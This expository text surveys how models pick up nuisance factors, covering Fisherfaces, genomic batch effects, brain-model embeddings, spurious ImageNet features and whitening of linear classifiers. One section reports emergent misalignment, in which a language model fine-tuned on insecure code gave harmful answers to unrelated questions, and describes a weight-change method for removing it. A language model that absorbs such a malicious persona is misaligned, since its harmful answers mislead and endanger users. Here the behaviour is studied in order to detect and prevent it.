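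For the second test, Belhumeur and colleagues took pictures of 16 people at Yale. Each person had ten pictures from one session, with different expressions, with and without glasses, and with a lamp in three positions. They removed one picture at a time, trained on the rest and tried to identify the removed picture. They did this for pictures cropped to the inner face and for pictures of the full face with some background:

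| Method | Errors, inner face (%) | Errors, full face (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Eigenfaces, 30 components** | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| **Eigenfaces, 30 components without the first three** | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| **Correlation** | 23.9 | 20.0 |
| **Linear Subspace** | 21.6 | 15.6 |
| **Fisherfaces** | 7.3 | 0.6 |

The Linear Subspace method lost most of its advantage here, because a smile or a wink moves the image out of the three-dimensional subspace. Fisherfaces gave little weight to the area around the mouth, which changes with expression, and more weight to the nose, cheeks and brow.

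Belhumeur and colleagues warn that the first few components are unlikely to represent lighting alone, so discarding them may also remove information about identity. The worked example with a correlation of 0.6 shows how this can happen. The error rates Belhumeur and colleagues report fit the warning but do not prove it, since Eigenfaces without the first three components may also have failed because of lighting that remained in later components.

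Martínez and Kak provide more direct evidence. They used seven pictures of each of 50 people, with various expressions and lighting conditions, and trained on two pictures per person, repeating this for all 21 possible pairs. With three dimensions, ordinary PCA beat both PCA without the first three components and Fisher's method in 13 of the 21 cases. In those 13 cases, the first three components were more useful for recognising people than the next three. With ten dimensions, ordinary PCA beat both in only 3 cases, and Fisher's method did best in the other 18.

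In another experiment, Belhumeur and colleagues changed the task instead of the lighting. They used 36 pictures, half of them of people wearing glasses, and classified each by whether the person wore glasses, which made glasses the core feature and identity a nuisance. Using ten eigenfaces gave a 52.6% error rate, no better than guessing, while using a single Fisher direction gave 5.3%. Eigenfaces are computed without labels, so relabeling the pictures changes only the Fisher direction.

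### What Fisher's method needs

PCA can run on unlabeled pictures, even with only one of each person. Fisher's method needs labels and several pictures of at least some people, because otherwise the within-class scatter is zero. It also needs enough pictures to estimate that scatter well. Martínez and Kak found that with two training pictures per person, PCA sometimes did better at every number of dimensions they tried, even though they favored Fisher's method by using its test results to choose its intermediate number of dimensions. With 13 training pictures per person, Fisher's method did better.

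Fisher's method does not necessarily need pictures of the people it will later have to recognise. Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001), in *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, computed both Fisher's and PCA's directions from half of the people in each test and measured recognition on the other half. On one large collection with 21 flash positions, Fisher's method recognised 96% of faces and PCA 89% when the room lights were on. When the lights were off, the figures were 69% and 61%. These gaps are much smaller than the largest in the Harvard tests. One reason may be that Gross and colleagues compared faces using a distance that divides out the variance of each direction, a form of whitening, which already reduces the influence of lighting on PCA's results.

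Labels do not protect against a confound, because Fisher's method discounts a nuisance factor only to the extent that it varies among pictures of the same person. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, two people whose identity numbers are +1 and −1 have average lighting numbers of +3 and −3, and lighting varies around those averages with variance 16. Suppose that measurement noise with variance 0.25 is added to the identity number. With two classes, and noise that is independent of the lighting, Fisher's method weights each number by the difference between the two averages divided by the within-class variance, which gives 2/0.25 = 8 for identity and 6/16 = 0.375 for lighting. The two people's average scores then differ by 8 × 2 + 0.375 × 6 = 18.25, of which lighting contributes 12%. If the noise had a variance of 4, lighting would contribute 69%.

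Something similar may have helped Fisherfaces on the Yale pictures, where using the full face instead of only the inner face cut the error rate from 7.3% to 0.6%. Belhumeur and colleagues attribute the improvement to the outline of the face, which differs between people. But each person's pictures were taken in a single session against a simple background, so their hairstyle hardly varied and nothing in the pictures would have led the method to discount it. Belhumeur and colleagues expect that the full-face error rate would have been much higher if hairstyles or backgrounds had changed, and perhaps higher than with the inner face alone.

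## Using principal components to find nuisance factors

PCA is also useful for auditing because it ranks components by variance, so a dominant nuisance factor is likely to appear among the top components even if nobody has labeled it. To find out what a component represents, the auditor usually compares it with records of where each example came from.

### The component-by-metadata test

The auditor first runs a set of inputs through the model and computes the principal components of the representations, which gives each input a score on each component. The next step is to regress every component's scores on every recorded field, such as site, device, date, annotator or demographic group. For a field with categories, the best prediction of a score is the average for its category, so the variance explained is

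R² = Σ_g n_g(z̄_g − z̄)² / Σᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)²

Here zᵢ is the score of input i, z̄ is the average score, and z̄_g is the average over the n_g inputs in category g. If component k has eigenvalue λₖ and the field explains a share R²ₖ of its variance, then the field explains a share Σₖ λₖR²ₖ / Σₖ λₖ of the representation's total variance. For example, if the hospital field explains half the variance of a component that holds 40% of the total, it explains at least 20% of the total.

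Even an irrelevant metadata field will explain some of the variance in a component by chance. With 200 scans from nine hospitals, the average R² from chance is 8/199, or about 4%. To allow for this, the auditor can shuffle the hospital labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels explain at least as much variance as the real ones. If some patients have several scans, the shuffle should keep each patient's scans together. Otherwise, the similarity between one person's scans can look like an effect of the hospital.

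Testing fifty components against six fields takes 300 regressions, of which about 15 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00017 here. Each test then needs at least 5,999 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × i/m, where i is its position, and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values.

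A field that is associated with the target can also appear to explain variance that is due to the target, as the background did in the toy example with correlated birds. For example, if one hospital treats most of the sick patients, repeating the regression separately for sick and healthy patients removes most of this problem.

Metadata can reveal only the factors that someone recorded, so the auditor should also look at the inputs with the highest and lowest scores on each component. Twenty pictures from each end may be enough to suggest that a component represents a particular property, such as a text overlay. Because people can find a pattern in almost any twenty pictures, the auditor should then label a fresh random sample for the suspected property and run the regression again.

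The low-variance components need testing too, since a factor there can still determine every answer, as the ±0.1 background did in the toy example. A factor can also be spread over several components. When two directions have equal variance, PCA's choice of axes between them is arbitrary, so a factor that lies along one direction may explain half the variance in each of two components. A probe on the full representation would still find it. None of these steps shows that the model uses the factor.

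### Batch effects in genomics

This kind of test is most established in genomics, where a single study may measure the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample. Laboratories process samples in batches, and the reagents, temperature, technician and ozone level can differ between batches. Researchers call the resulting differences in measurements batch effects, and check for them by comparing the principal components with the processing date or group.

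In nine public datasets from before 2011, between 32% and 99.5% of the measured features varied significantly with the processing date or group (the batch), depending on the dataset. The datasets cover gene activity, DNA copy number, DNA methylation, proteins and sequencing. In all nine, the batch was also associated with one of the top five principal components. Six of the datasets also recorded a biological outcome. The batch matched its closest component better than the outcome did in four of them and worse in one. In the sixth, batch and outcome coincided completely, so they matched equally well.

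The processing date is often a proxy for unrecorded factors. In the sequencing data, 32% of features varied with the date, but 73% varied with the second principal component. Only 17% varied with the biological outcome, so the component probably reflected an unrecorded technical factor.

Batch effects have produced false findings. One study reported that 1,097 of roughly 4,200 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian descent, but the processing dates also differed between the two groups. Comparing two dates within the same population revealed even more differences. A company's blood test for ovarian cancer was based on a study in which disease status was almost inseparable from the processing day. The US Food and Drug Administration blocked the test pending further validation.

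PCA plots can also show no obvious sign of a nuisance factor. *Why Is There a Lack of Consensus on Molecular Subgroups of Glioblastoma?* coloured PCA plots of 340 brain tumour samples by treatment centre and by batch, and found no gross clustering by either. However, a plot of the first few components would not reveal a batch effect in later ones.

Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, found batch effects in the representations of two networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity, BrainLM and SwiFT. They applied the networks, without further training, to scans of people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The scans clustered by site in a PCA plot. One site recorded three batches with the same scanner type and settings, yet the third batch formed a separate cluster. Removing the effects of age and gender changed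 little. A linear classifier using BrainLM's representations identified which of nine sites a scan came from with 94.3% accuracy, but the diagnosis with only 66.7%. The figures for SwiFT were 89.5% and 71.1%.

### Surrogate variable analysis

If nobody recorded the batch, one can try to estimate it from the data. One approach is to include the top principal components as extra predictors when testing each gene for an association with the disease, but these components may capture the effect of the disease as well as the batch. One could remove the disease's effect first and compute components of what remains, but this also removes the part of the batch effect that correlates with the disease. Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, tried a version of each approach and found that they sometimes produced more bias than no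 adjustment.

Their own method, surrogate variable analysis, has four steps:

1. Regress each gene on the disease, compute components of the residuals, and keep those that explain more variation than chance would.
2. For each of these components, find the genes associated with it.
3. Return to the original data for those genes and estimate the pattern they share, which is the surrogate variable.
4. Include the surrogate variables as predictors when testing each gene for the disease, with a separate coefficient for each gene.

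The third step recovers the overlap between batch and disease that the first step removed. Leek and Storey tested the method on simulated studies of 20 samples and 1,000 genes, in which a hidden factor had an average correlation of 0.5 with the disease. The estimated surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.94 with the hidden factor.

Leek and Storey also tried surrogate variable analysis on kidney samples from 133 patients, some from the outer part of the organ and some from the inner, without telling the method which was which. The top surrogate variable correlated with tissue type at 0.86. The original study was a search for genes whose activity changes with age. Leek and Storey found 422 such genes when they ignored tissue type, 795 when they adjusted for the recorded tissue type, and a number in between when they adjusted for the surrogate variable instead. In a comparison of two types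 of breast tumour, adjustment had the opposite effect, cutting the number of significant genes from 96 to 52, because some of the apparent differences between the types had come from a division within one of them.

Surrogate variables are unlabeled too. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* warns that the method can remove unknown but important biological differences and requires recomputing the variables for every new dataset. The method assumes that whatever varies strongly and isn't the variable of interest is a nuisance, which would be a bad assumption in a study of a disease with undiscovered subtypes.

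### When batch and biology coincide

No correction can separate the batch from the disease if the two coincide exactly. Suppose that a measurement x follows

x = μ + βg + γb + noise

where g is 1 for patients and 0 for controls, b is 1 for the second batch and 0 for the first, β is the effect of the disease and γ is the effect of the batch. If all patients are in the second batch and all controls in the first, then g = b for every sample, and the formula becomes

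x = μ + (β + γ)g + noise

The data can determine only the sum β + γ. A disease effect of 2 with no batch effect predicts the same measurements as a batch effect of 2 with no disease effect. More samples of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help divide it between the two effects. Separating the effects requires some patients in the first batch, some controls in the second, or outside knowledge about one of the effects. *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* describes layouts with only one treatment in each batch as extreme but not uncommon.

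Partial overlap also makes the estimate of β less precise. If g and b have a correlation of ρ, adjusting for batch multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.6 when ρ is 0.6 and about 10 when ρ is 0.95. Many researchers subtract the estimated batch effect first and then analyse the corrected data as if there had never been a batch effect. But the estimated batch effect has some error, and subtracting it adds the same error to every sample in that batch. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* explains that ignoring the resulting correlations usually makes p-values too small when groups are unevenly spread over batches.

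Tao and colleagues deliberately confounded diagnosis with site. Using SwiFT's representations, a classifier distinguished patients from controls with 76.9% accuracy at one site and 72.0% at another. When all the controls came from the first site and all the patients from the second, accuracy rose to 100%. It was also 100% when they swapped the groups, and when the task was to tell the two sites apart using only controls. The classifier could therefore separate patients from controls perfectly in the confounded data by recognising the site.

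ComBat is a common correction that adjusts the average and spread of each batch. Applying it to the representations from all nine sites reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the site from 94.3% to 28.5% for BrainLM. But a nonlinear classifier still got 64.0%, so an auditor who checked the correction with only a linear classifier would overestimate how well it worked. After the correction, the linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the diagnosis hardly changed for BrainLM and fell from 71.1% to 61.0% for SwiFT.

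### Spurious components in an ImageNet classifier

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tied PCA more closely to a classifier's behaviour by running it on what each unit contributes to the answer. They studied classifiers trained on the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. For an image x with representation φ(x), they multiplied each number in the representation by its weight wₖ in the final layer's score for class k:

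ψₖ(x) = wₖ ⊙ φ(x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each number by the weight in the same position. The class score is the sum of these products plus a constant. In the toy example, a background of ±3 with a weight of 0 becomes 0 and disappears from the PCA. A background of ±0.1 with a weight of 20 becomes ±2 and ranks above the bird's ±1. Multiplying a unit's output by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the product, and therefore the PCA, unchanged.

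Neuhaus and colleagues then computed the components separately for each class, using only that class's training images. The contribution of component l to the class score is

αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩⟨ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ, vₗ⟩

where vₗ is the direction of the component, ψ̄ₖ is the class average, and ⟨1, vₗ⟩ is the sum of the entries of vₗ. The class score is a constant plus the sum of all these contributions. Among pictures of hummingbirds, for instance, the second component represented bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the training images. A feature present in every image of a class would not vary within the class, so this method could miss it.

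The network had 2,048 units in its penultimate layer and so 2,048 components per class, too many for a person to examine for every class. For each of the 128 components with the highest variance, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a limit, to make αₗ as large as possible. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. The network had to be trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because the procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network.

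A machine learning researcher then reviewed the ten components for each class, looking at each component's generated image, the five training images with the highest αₗ, and heat maps of the regions responsible. A component counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly fell outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 candidates. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, in 233 classes. An earlier search, Salient ImageNet, had found 630 in 357 classes, but it used looser criteria and examined single units instead of components.

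To test whether these features could trigger a wrong answer by themselves, Neuhaus and colleagues searched 9 million photographs for images with a high αₗ but without the class object. Their test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such images for each of 100 features, including feeders without hummingbirds and graffiti without freight cars. For each class, they computed the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives the class a higher probability on a random test image of the class than on a random image of the spurious feature. An AUC of 1 means the classifier's probabilities separate the two sets of images perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

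The network used for the search averaged 0.630. Other networks trained only on the 1,000 classes did better, with ConvNeXt-L reaching 0.803. Pretraining the same architecture on the larger ImageNet-21k, which includes some of the spurious objects as classes, raised this to 0.910. Neuhaus and colleagues included an image only if at least two of four chosen classifiers misclassified it. This makes those four look worse than they would on a random sample of such images, so comparing them with other networks is not entirely fair.

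Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts any positive contribution of a spurious component from the class score, without retraining. For the original network, it raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. To apply the repair to another network, they searched that network's own weighted representation for the direction that varies most closely with αₗ. The AUC gains were smaller in these networks, from 0.882 to 0.907 for one strong network and from 0.910 to 0.913 for the pretrained ConvNeXt-L. The original network and a close relative had the most room for improvement, but the matched directions may also capture the spurious features less well in other networks.

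These were image classifiers from the early 2020s, and a person had to make a judgement about every class to find their spurious features. More recently, researchers working on language models have looked for spurious factors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights.

### Reading a confound from the weight change

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can have unintended effects. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a confound. The code was generated with instructions to include hidden vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would, so every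 example taught both the task and the malicious persona.

Their method looks at the weight change ΔW, the difference between a layer's weights before and after fine-tuning. The singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, writes this matrix as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the singular values σ in decreasing order. Each term responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds a multiple of one direction u to its output. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, u₁ and v₁ are close to the directions of the spurious factor:

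- **Coherence.** The spurious factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the strength of the push varies. The simplest version of the theorem uses one pair of directions, and a longer version allows several.
- **Task complexity.** The push from the task is spread over many directions, as one would expect if insecure code includes many kinds of vulnerability.
- **Surprise.** The original model does not expect the spurious factor to accompany the task, so learning the association requires a much larger push than learning the task.

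The theorem limits how far the recovered directions can be from the true ones. The error has two parts. The first shrinks as the spurious push gets stronger relative to the task's or as the task spreads over more directions, and only the second shrinks with more examples. If the spurious push is five times as strong as the task's and the task is spread over 16 directions, the product of u₁'s and v₁'s overlaps with their true directions is at least 0.9 before allowing for the second part. An overlap of 1 means that the directions are identical. The proof treats the weight change as a sum of the examples' gradients, which is only an approximation because gradients change during training.

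The repair, called GRASP, starts again from the original model and fine-tunes it a second time. At each step, it removes from the gradient g its component along u₁v₁ᵀ:

g ← g − (u₁ᵀg v₁)u₁v₁ᵀ

This prevents the model from strengthening its use of the factor in that direction, while leaving intact whatever it had already learned there. The main results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
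|---|---|---|---|
| **Insecure code** | Misaligned answers | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| | Vulnerable code, the intended task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| **Bad medical advice** | Misaligned answers | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| | Adherence to the intended style, out of 5 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| **Right-leaning financial posts** | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| | Substance of financial advice, out of 5 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

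The first result is weaker than it looks, because the 59.1% falls to 4.0% when incoherent answers are excluded. GRASP also took three passes through the data to reach 92.3% on the task, and had reached 86.2% after two. In the medical experiment, misaligned answers fell from about 20 to about 5 out of 800. In the political experiment, the original model had a 0.336 probability of giving a right-leaning answer, so GRASP removed a little over half of the shift. But the original model also scored 1.69 on financial substance, so both kinds of fine-tuning made it worse at the task they were supposed to teach.

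Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the top direction in the insecure-code model must represent the persona, because blocking it removed the misalignment and preserved the task. The preserved task is weaker evidence than it seems, since the model could have learned the task along other directions during the second fine-tuning. Similarly, when they blocked a direction found from labeled answers for comparison, misalignment fell to 1.0% after one pass through the data but rose to 9.8% after two, apparently because the model had come to represent the persona in other ways.

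The method should find no spurious factor when the original model already makes the association. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, and emergent misalignment did not appear. By Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' reasoning, a helpful teacher could be expected to produce such examples, so the third assumption fails and the theorem gives no guarantee about the top direction. The same reasoning implies that the method can miss a confound the model learned before fine-tuning, if fine-tuning barely strengthens it.

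The decomposition always returns a top direction, even when there is no confound. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend checking for a large drop after the first singular value, or after the first few if the factor needs several directions, and checking that it recurs across layers and random splits of the data. On average, the first singular value was 2.3 times the second in the medical experiments and 2.8 times in the political ones. A simple task could also produce such a drop, because its push would be concentrated in a few directions. Someone therefore still has to inspect the top direction before deciding to block it.

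## Why linear classifiers prefer high-variance directions, and what whitening changes

People often freeze a trained network and fit a linear classifier to its representation, either to test whether the network encodes a property or to reuse the representation for a new task. These classifiers tend to rely on high-variance directions even when other directions predict the label equally well. Holstege and colleagues trace this tendency to the standard fitting methods and propose whitening the representation first. This linear transformation gives the data unit variance in every direction and removes correlations between coordinates.

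### Why high-variance directions are cheap

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of wᵀx, where x is a representation after subtracting the average. An example's margin is y wᵀx, which is positive when the classifier is right. If one w separates the two classes perfectly, so do infinitely many others. The max-margin classifier is the one that solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example i

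On separable data, logistic regression trained by gradient descent gradually approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss, also approaches this direction as the penalty shrinks to zero.

To see which directions the problem favors, let uₖ be the k-th principal component of the representations and λₖ its variance. The whitened coordinates of an input are zₖ = uₖᵀx/√λₖ, and the matching coefficients are vₖ = √λₖ uₖᵀw. The score wᵀx equals Σₖ vₖzₖ, so the margins stay the same, but the quantity to minimise becomes

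‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ

Each zₖ has a variance of 1, so vₖ measures how much direction k contributes to the score. The penalty for that contribution is its square divided by the direction's variance. In the earlier face example, identity had a variance of 1 and lighting a variance of 25, so a contribution of 1 has a penalty of 1 through identity but only 0.04 through lighting.

The same substitution works for an L2 penalty of any strength τ. The loss becomes the average logistic loss plus τ Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ, so the penalty is again larger for low-variance directions.

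Stopping training early has a similar effect. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth et al., 2020) works this out for a linear model with squared error. If the coefficients start at zero, then after training time t the coefficient along direction k has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λₖt) of the distance to its final value, where λₖ is the variance along that direction. If lighting has variance 25 and identity has variance 1, then at t = 0.1 the lighting coefficient has covered 92% of the distance and the identity coefficient less than 10%.

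The penalty and early stopping matter because the max-margin argument may not describe the classifiers people train. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that new last layers approach the max-margin solution extremely slowly, and that the smallest training margin poorly predicts accuracy on individual groups.

Whitening does not change the classifier's predictions if the data are not separable, there is no penalty on the weights, and training runs to convergence. This is because the substitution gives every w an equivalent v with the same scores.

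Holstege and colleagues measure how strongly a classifier relies on high-variance directions with the Rayleigh quotient,

wᵀΣw / wᵀw

where Σ is the covariance matrix. This is the variance of the score divided by the squared length of the weights, and it lies between zero and the largest eigenvalue. In the toy representation with ±1 for the bird and ±3 for the background, in equal combinations, it is 1 for a classifier that uses only the bird, 9 for one that uses only the background and 5 for equal weights. They call a classifier with a higher quotient "simpler". But this is a different sense of simplicity from the number of thresholds that a feature needs, since multiplying the bird's number by 10 would make the bird the simpler feature.

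### How noise takes care of the exceptions

A linear classifier can use a high-variance background with small weights, but that only partly explains why it relies on the background, because a classifier that used only the background would get the unusual training pictures wrong. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show how a max-margin classifier can fit such unusual examples and still rely on a shortcut. Their data have a core feature that always equals the label, a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and 298 coordinates of noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

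The model got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% on the others. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and fit the exceptions by memorising their noise.

The classifier can memorise the exceptions because each has its own pattern of noise. If the noise weights are a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by its label, the margin of each exception rises in proportion to the number of noise coordinates, d. The margins of the other examples shift randomly by an amount that grows only with √d. With enough noise coordinates, the classifier can therefore correct the exceptions without misclassifying the rest. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier then relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature, provided the shortcut is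 large enough and the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data. This can happen even with fewer coordinates than training examples.

### What whitening changes

After whitening, the data has the same variance in every direction, so no direction has an advantage because of its variance. In the original coordinates, the whitened max-margin classifier minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more. Any margin above 1 therefore increases the quantity being minimised. A classifier that relies on the background gives usual pictures larger margins than unusual ones, whereas one that relies only on a perfect core feature can give every picture a margin of exactly 1.

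Holstege and colleagues prove what this classifier tends to in a setup much like that of Puli and colleagues. The core feature is the label plus noise of variance σ². The spurious feature is an attribute of +1 or −1, plus noise of the same variance, all multiplied by a scale γ. There are also q coordinates of pure noise. If ρ is the correlation between the attribute and the label in training, and ζ = 1 + σ², the coefficients tend to

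core: (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²)

spurious: ρσ²/(γ(ζ² − ρ²))

With γ = 5, σ² = 0.01 and an attribute that matches the label 90% of the time (ρ = 0.8), the core coefficient is 0.37/0.3801, or about 0.97, and the spurious coefficient is 0.008/1.9005, or about 0.004. The spurious feature is five times as large, so it contributes about 0.02 to the score. This contribution doesn't depend on γ, because scaling up the feature shrinks its coefficient by the same factor.

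These limits are the coefficients from regressing the label on the two features with unlimited data. Whitening therefore removes the advantage of a large scale, but a confound can still get weight because it is informative. If σ² were 1 instead of 0.01, the core feature would contribute about 0.40 and the spurious one 0.24.

The theorem applies when there are more noise dimensions than samples and both grow without limit in a fixed ratio. Finite datasets can be far from this limit. For 1,000 samples, 2,000 noise dimensions and the noise level that Holstege and colleagues used in their simulations, a formula from their proof gives contributions of roughly 0.64 and 0.28. When noise dimensions outnumber samples, the whitened classifier gives every training example a margin of exactly 1 and has the smallest ‖w‖² of all classifiers that do so. The ordinary max-margin classifier differs only in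 allowing margins larger than 1. The theorem does not describe the unwhitened classifier, so it does not by itself show how much whitening helps.

A second result is that when there are fewer dimensions than samples and the core and spurious features have no noise, the whitened classifier uses only the core feature, with probability one. Simulations with 1,000 samples were broadly consistent with the theory. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than samples, and still did much better than no preprocessing when there were more.

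### Directions with almost no variance

Whitening divides each direction by its estimated standard deviation, which distorts the data badly if the estimated variance is close to zero. Suppose 900 independent directions all have a true variance of 1, and we estimate the covariance matrix from 1,000 samples. By a standard result on random matrices, the smallest estimated variance will be around 0.003, so whitening will stretch that direction by a factor of almost 20, although it is no more informative than the others.

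In the theorem, the noise coefficients add random error to the score of a new example. With the values used above, that error has a standard deviation of about 0.1 when there are twice as many noise dimensions as samples. When there are only 1% more noise dimensions than samples, the standard deviation is about 1, as large as the contribution of the core feature. Holstege and colleagues saw poor accuracy in their simulations when they used the raw covariance matrix with equal numbers of noise dimensions and samples.

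The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimated variances toward more plausible values. Holstege and colleagues used a method by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf that keeps the principal components and adjusts each eigenvalue separately. On the two image benchmarks, shrinkage gave slightly higher average accuracy than raw whitening, but the difference was not statistically significant. On MultiNLI it made almost no difference, because that dataset has far more examples than dimensions.

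### Whitening on the standard test sets

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and CelebA with ten random seeds, and BERT on MultiNLI with five. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to each model's final representation and chose the penalty strength without group labels.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which scales each coordinate to unit variance but leaves the coordinates correlated. Whitening also brought a statistically significant gain on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. More recent networks gave similar results with three seeds each, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

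The two Waterbirds figures imply that standardisation was about ten points worse than no preprocessing. Standardisation can fail when units are correlated. If 100 units all carry the same background signal and one unit carries the bird, standardising gives each unit a variance of 1, but the shared background direction has a variance of 100. This doesn't explain why standardisation did worse than no preprocessing. Holstege and colleagues report that standardisation lowered the Rayleigh quotient, though by less than whitening did, so a lower quotient doesn't guarantee better worst-group accuracy. Similarly, whitening lowered the quotient on MultiNLI but left worst-group accuracy about the same.

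Holstege and colleagues also added whitening to three existing methods for reducing reliance on spurious features, and it improved two of them on Waterbirds. Most other differences were not significant, but whitening lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points when they combined it with NeuronTune, a method that removes units with high values on misclassified examples.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

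On Waterbirds, whitening improved Deep Feature Reweighting, the repair that gave the bird network a new last layer, among other methods. Kirichenko and colleagues balanced the groups by keeping every held-out example from the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others. They fitted the new layer ten times, with a new random draw each time, and averaged the weights. Holstege and colleagues replaced the original penalty, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero, with an L2 penalty, so the gain from whitening may not carry over to the original method.

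Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on the three standard datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments to classify as toxic or not, where the nuisance factor is which demographic groups a comment mentions. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group distributionally robust optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
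| **CelebA** | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| **MultiNLI** | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| **CivilComments** | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The last method needs group labels for the whole training set, while Deep Feature Reweighting needs them only for a much smaller held-out set.

A new last layer cannot add features, so these gains show that networks still contain core features after ordinary training on confounded data. The failure with cars and trucks, where a handwritten digit matched the label in every training picture, was an exception. When the pictures below the digit were easier, the networks also scored 0% on the worst group, but a new last layer could still distinguish a 7 from a 9, or a coat from a dress, with high accuracy.

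Reweighting learned features has limits even when the representation still contains the core feature. When shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary ImageNet network classified 21.4% of pictures by shape. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. In their training data, nearly half of the benign cases but none of the malignant ones had coloured patches on the skin. Accuracy on malignant lesions without patches rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. The benign lesions without patches became the worst group, so the lowest accuracy of any group rose by about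 13 points, less than the 21-point gain on malignant lesions without patches.

Le and colleagues also used heat maps to examine single units. Some units that kept a large weight responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. A last layer cannot separate two features within a single unit, though it might cancel one of them using other units. Le and colleagues caution that the heat maps may be inaccurate.

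Balancing the data appears to matter more than retraining. Hill and colleagues found that retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, but a large improvement when the groups were better balanced.

### When the high-variance directions are the useful ones

Whitening needs no group labels, but it helps only if the high-variance directions are misleading. Often these directions carry the signal, and the low-variance ones are mostly noise. Wadia and colleagues show that in that case whitening can reduce accuracy on new data or prevent generalisation altogether.

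The argument applies to networks whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. Such a network can learn about its inputs only through K = XᵀX, the matrix of inner products between examples (the columns of X). If there are no more examples than dimensions, whitening the training and test data together turns K into the identity matrix. K then contains no information about which training examples a test example resembles, so the network can do no better than guess. Whitening based on the training data alone still allows some generalisation.

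Wadia and colleagues trained plain networks on whitened and unwhitened images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They found a 20% gap between the two with about ten times as many examples as dimensions, although the theory predicts that whitening does little harm when examples greatly outnumber dimensions.

Holstege and colleagues reply that the information whitening removes favors simple features, so losing it can help when those features are spurious. The two results are compatible. Wadia and colleagues mostly trained networks from scratch and tested them on the same kind of data, whereas Holstege and colleagues whitened a trained network's output and measured accuracy on groups that break the training correlation. Holstege and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes high-variance features are spurious, which may not be true of the negation words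 in MultiNLI.

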